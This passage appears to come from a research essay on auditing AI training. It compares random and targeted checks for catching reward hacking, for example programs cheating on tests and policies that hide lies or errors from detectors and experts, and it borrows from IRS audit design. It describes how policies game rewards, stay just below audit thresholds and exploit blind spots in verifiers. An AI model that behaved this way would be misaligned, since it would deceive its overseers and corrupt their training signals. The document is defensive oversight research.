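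Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, analysed this problem for programs that cheat on their tests. They proved that weighted random checks give the same expected gradient as checking everything if GRPO only subtracts the average reward, but not if it also divides by the standard deviation. They then calculated the average push towards cheating for a group of four cheating programs and four honest failures, where each program that passed its tests had a 28% chance of being checked. The push was +0.468 without checks and −0.468 with every program checked. With weighted checks and the division, it was +0.016, so the checks removed almost all of the push towards cheating but did not discourage it. At lower checking rates, the push returns to its unchecked value.

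Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, provide independent evidence from a task where the rewards are random for another reason. They trained a language model to predict the probability that switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell. With standard GRPO, its predictions differed from the observed frequencies by 29 percentage points on average, because training pushed them towards the extremes. Without the division by the standard deviation, the gap was about 4 points and accuracy was almost unchanged.

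A developer can therefore leave out the division, or apply the importance weights after it. For the second method, the developer checks every output in a randomly chosen group, calculates how much the verdicts change the normalised advantages, and divides that change by the group's chance of selection. Even then, the result holds only for the average gradient. Common optimisers rescale and clip gradients, so the average step can still differ from the step that full checking would produce.

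### Weighted checks in training

Li, Wang and colleagues tested these schemes on the coding environment of Wong, Engels and Nanda and on Countdown-Code, where a model can cheat on an arithmetic puzzle by changing the target number. Training started from models that already cheated in about a quarter of their outputs. The researchers ran a stricter automatic verifier on only some of the programs that passed the ordinary tests, although checking all of them would have been practical.

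Unweighted random checks did little to reduce cheating in the coding environment. A cheating program earned 3.5 points if unchecked and −2.5 if caught, so with a third of passing programs checked, cheating still earned about 1.5 points on average, compared with 0.5 for an honest program that failed. In the last ten steps, 46 to 56% of outputs were cheating programs, about as many as without checks.

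In Countdown-Code, weighted checks reduced cheating to about 2% or less in every run where the weighting was compatible with GRPO and cheating earned less on average than an honest failure. In one run where the two earned the same on average, about 15% of outputs still involved cheating at the end. In a single run in the coding environment, weighted checks of whole groups left cheating in 0.8% of outputs at a checking rate of only 10%.

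The noise reduced accuracy. The table compares each scheme in Countdown-Code with a targeted rule that checks whole groups, starting with the puzzles on which the fewest sampled programs passed. Each scheme except the full check had a budget of 28% of passing programs.

| Scheme | Accuracy on new puzzles, compared with the targeted rule |
|---|---|
| Every passing program checked | Between 2.2 points lower and 2.1 points higher |
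| Weighted random checks of single programs | 6.1 to 11.8 points lower |
| Weighted random checks of whole groups | 8.0 to 11.5 points lower |
| Weighted checks with unequal probabilities and a floor of 0.1 (one run) | 1.2 points lower |

Full checking has the same expected gradient as the weighted schemes and did not lose accuracy, so the loss must come from the randomness and from where the checks fell. The unequal scheme recovered most of the lost accuracy. It is the closest test so far of what a developer of long reports would want. It puts more checks where they are most useful, keeps a minimum chance of a random check everywhere, and uses weights to correct for the unequal chances. But its probabilities came from a separate set of 5,250 fully checked programs, which are not counted in the budget.

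The targeted rule did well without any correction for unequal selection, partly because it used the number of other programs that passed on the same puzzle, which a single program cannot change by rewording. But its success depended on the penalty and the budget. When programs caught cheating in the coding environment got the same reward as honest failures instead of a heavier penalty, cheating spread to problems where most programs passed and the rule rarely selected any, and 46% of outputs ended up cheating. At a 10% budget, the rule failed even with the heavier penalty.

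In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) keep the correction separate from the reward. They check each accepted answer with probability 1, 0.5 or 0.25, use the weighted verdicts to estimate which update would increase cheating, and subtract it from the ordinary update. The method needs verdicts only on the accepted answers they check, and it does not divide by the group's standard deviation. According to Li, Wang and colleagues, it shows that partial checks are enough when the correction outweighs the pressure to cheat.

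All these tests used automatic verifiers to check whole answers. Human checks of single claims would be fewer, so noise would probably be a greater problem.

### What random checks cost compared with targeted ones

In an appendix, Cundy and Gleave ask whether expert labels would be better spent at random than on the answers their detector flags. They give both methods the same number of labels and assume that the policy does not adapt to the detector. The number is

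L/p + N·(r·p + f·(1 − p))

where L is the number of lies needed to train the detector, p the share of answers that are lies, N the total number of answers (120,000), r the detector's recall and f its false positive rate. The L/p term is the cost of finding enough lies by random search.

As in their main experiments, an undetected lie earns 2, a detected lie −1 and a truthful answer 1. If experts check a random share q of all answers, a lie earns 2 − 3q on average. With a recall of 80%, the targeted method always gives a lie −0.4. The random method gives different results in three settings:

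| Share of lies | Lies used to train the detector | Expert labels | Share checked at random | Average reward for a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,000 | 54,600 | 45.5% | 0.635 |
| 10% | 3,000 | 40,680 | 33.9% | 0.983 |
| 10% | 300 | 18,000 | 15% | 1.55 |

The values in the last column follow from the equation in the appendix, although the appendix prints −0.29, 0.24 and 1.475. The correction does not change the conclusions. Random checks favour honesty with 54,600 or 40,680 labels and lying with 18,000. The margin with 40,680 labels is very small, because lying becomes the better strategy once experts check fewer than 40,000 answers, a third of the total.

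Targeting helps most clearly when lies are rare and the detector needs few labels for training. Using the detector to assign 15,000 of the 18,000 labels would find about 9,600 lies, while assigning all 18,000 at random would find 1,800. Cundy and Gleave add that when lies are rare, training the detector may use most of the labels, so a less accurate detector that needs fewer examples can be the better choice.

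Their comparison gives a caught lie the same reward under both methods. Importance weighting would change that. At a 15% checking rate, any reward below about −4.7 for a caught lie makes lying unprofitable on average, and full weighting would set it at −18. Random checks could then discourage lying with 18,000 labels too, though with more noise. (SOLiD's labellers choose between two answers and do not assign rewards, so the weight would have to go on the checked pairs when the reward model trains.)

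Targeting would also lose some of its advantage if the policy adapted to the detector. If the policy learned to lower the detector's recall below a third, as some SOLiD policies probably did, the targeted method would favour lying. The policy's wording doesn't affect the probability of a random check.

Wang and colleagues compared random and targeted audits in a training run where the policy could adapt. The targeted audits checked a response when one reward model scored it much higher than another did. Both methods improved the policy's win rate by roughly 0.3 percentage points per thousand audits. As the policy changed, the share of responses that received targeted audits rose from 5% to 8.2%.

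They also looked for responses bunched just below the audit threshold, using a method economists apply to tax data. The excess of responses there was 3.7% under targeted audits and 0.1% under random ones. The uncertainty range for the difference just includes zero, so the result is only preliminary evidence that a policy can learn to stay below a threshold.

### Telling fewer errors from hidden errors

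Random checks can reveal evasion even if the developer never uses them in the reward. Suppose a batch of reports has 10,000 segments, of which 500 are wrong. The rule selects 1,000 segments with a recall of 70%, so the experts find 350 errors. After training, they select another 1,000 and find only 100. Several explanations fit:

| | Before training | Fewer errors | Evasion | Some of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
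| Wrong segments | 500 | 143 | 500 | 250 |
| Recall | 70% | 70% | 20% | 40% |
| Errors found among the 1,000 selected | 350 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Errors among the 9,000 others | 150 | 43 | 400 | 150 |
| Errors expected in 300 random checks of the others | 5 | 1.4 | 13.3 | 5 |

A random sample of 300 unselected segments would contain about one error if the policy had become more accurate and about 13 if it had only learned to evade. If the developer treated six or more errors as a sign of evasion, the chance of mistaking either case for the other would be below 1%. In the mixed case, the policy makes half as many errors but just as many reach the reader, so the sample looks the same as before training.

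The sample also gives a rough estimate of recall. Each error in it represents about 30 errors among the 9,000, so 13 errors suggest about 390, plus the 100 that the rule found. Because a count of 13 is statistically uncertain, recall could be anywhere from 13% to 33%. If the sample contains one error, the range is 37% to 99%, which is enough to rule out severe evasion but not to detect a modest decline in recall.

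Smaller changes need far more checks. To have an 80% chance of telling an error rate of 2% from one of 4%, at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02×0.98 + 0.04×0.96) / 0.02² ≈ 1,140

random checks in each period. With 300 checks per period, the chance of detecting the difference is only about 30%. At the pace of the specialists in the study by Huang and colleagues, 1,140 checks would take more than 700 expert-hours. A developer could combine several periods to reach that number, but would then notice the change later.

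#### Combining targeting with an unbiased estimate

Tax authorities also want both to catch evasion and to measure it. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs separate audits for each aim. To estimate unpaid tax, it audits about 15,000 returns a year, chosen at random within groups of similar taxpayers. It chooses most of its other audits by risk.

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes a method, developed with the IRS, that serves both aims with the same audits. It sorts tax returns into bands by predicted risk, gives higher-risk bands a higher probability of being picked, and draws returns at random within each picked band. Every return has a known chance of selection, so dividing each result by that chance gives an unbiased estimate for all returns. The method can also set a minimum probability for each band, which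 works like a random floor.

They simulated 600 audits a year on real audit results from 2006 to 2014:

| How returns were chosen | Unpaid tax found | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted risk | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Bands, tuned for revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Bands, tuned for a steadier estimate | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% |
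| At random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

The band method found about 95% as much tax as pure targeting and removed nearly all of the bias. But its estimates varied so much that a single one could easily be further from the truth than the biased estimate. A compromise, in which 10% of the audits were random and a statistical model filled in the rest, did better on this count. It had a bias of 6.1% and a spread of 7.5%, and found $41.3 million in tax.

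The unbiased estimate is especially useful to a developer worried about evasion, because a model that fills in unchecked segments learns from past errors and could become much more biased if the policy finds a new way to hide its errors. The simulation by Henderson and colleagues does not test this effect, since it used tax returns that were already filed and the taxpayers could not react to the new method.

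### A second rule, kept out of training

Random checks find few errors when errors are rare. A second selection rule, not used in training, can direct some evaluation checks to segments more likely to contain errors. Cundy and Gleave recommend held-out monitoring of this kind to see whether a policy has adapted to the detector used for labelling.

Matt MacDermott's example from the discussion of chain-of-thought monitoring gives the reason for keeping the rule out of training. In that example, a test was far more informative if the developer used it only to reject finished models. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025), he accepts that a held-out test cannot rescue a poor starting point. If 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, only 2% of the models that pass are aligned. A commenter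 also points out that training methods tend to succeed or fail together, so trying another one after a failure may help less than the example implies. A reply to the post, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that the choice between training on a measure and holding it in reserve depends on the measure. What a developer leaves out of training determines how well it can measure the result.

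Suppose that under pure evasion, a held-out rule marks 900 of the 9,000 unselected segments as risky, and these contain 200 of the 400 hidden errors. If experts check 150 of the 900 and 150 of the other 8,100, they find about 37 errors, almost three times the 13 they would find with 300 purely random checks. They can then weight the results by their selection probabilities to estimate the total number of hidden errors about as precisely as with the random checks.

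Without the checks outside its risky group, the held-out rule would give only a minimum for the number of hidden errors. It may also share the training rule's weaknesses, as the judges in Wong, Engels and Nanda's experiments did. A developer could measure in advance how much the rules' weaknesses overlap by training a test policy with known errors against one rule and recording how far the others' recall falls.

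#### Retraining the rule on random checks

Once random checks expose a new kind of hidden error, the developer can retrain the selection rule to recognise it. Verdicts on selected segments are not enough for this, because they mostly show errors that the rule already catches. The IRS similarly trains one of its main risk scores on random audits and leaves out the audits that the score helped to choose. But Henderson and colleagues found in simulations that adding non-random audits improved the predictions, so a developer may do best to train on both kinds of check, as long as the random checks continue.

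Retraining the selection rule needs many examples. Cundy and Gleave base their calculation on a detector trained on 300 lies, which caught 80% of lies with a false positive rate of 5%. Under pure evasion, where 4.4% of unselected segments are wrong, collecting 300 hidden errors would take about 6,750 random checks, or about 2,400 with the held-out rule's help. But retraining the selection rule on errors found by the held-out rule would pass some of the held-out rule's information into training and make the held-out rule less independent.

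The policy can also adapt to the new rule. Cundy and Gleave suggest a detector that keeps learning during training but did not test one. Importance weighting makes such changes easier to manage because the expected penalty stays at c·e however the rule changes, as long as the developer records each segment's selection probability at the time of the draw.

### Errors that experts do not recognise

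Everything so far assumes that an expert who checks a wrong segment sees that it is wrong. If the expert recognises an error with probability d, importance weighting makes the expected penalty

c·e·d

A small change in the policy then shifts the penalty by c·(d·de + e·dd). The policy no longer earns a reward for escaping selection, but it can still earn one for misleading the expert. Li, Wang and colleagues note that their own method has the same limit, since a strong verifier with blind spots would push the policy towards those blind spots.

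Random checks do not reveal this kind of evasion either. In the batch with 500 errors, the number of errors and the rule's recall might stay the same after training, while experts recognise only 29% of the errors they see. They would then find 100 of the 350 selected errors. In the random sample of 300, they would see five errors and recognise about 1.4. The developer would expect the same two numbers if the policy had become much more accurate.

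Experts who reject correct segments inflate the error count. If they wrongly reject 1% of correct segments, a random sample of 300 will contain about three false errors, twice the number of real errors in the improvement case. In the reward, a false rejection at s = 0.05 counts 20 times. With this weighting, the average penalty on correct claims no longer depends on how risky they look, so the policy gains nothing by making true claims look safe, but the reward can be very noisy.

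A developer can estimate d by mixing segments with known errors into the experts' work, as Huang and colleagues did with hidden claims, or by giving a second expert more time to re-examine some accepted segments. The estimate needs regular updating because Wen and colleagues' experiments suggest that recognition can fall during training. It helps to take the known errors from the current policy's own output, since planted errors may be easier to spot. Even the IRS's random audits, which go through a return almost line by line, miss some unreported income, and Henderson and colleagues note that the agency adjusts its estimates statistically to account for this.
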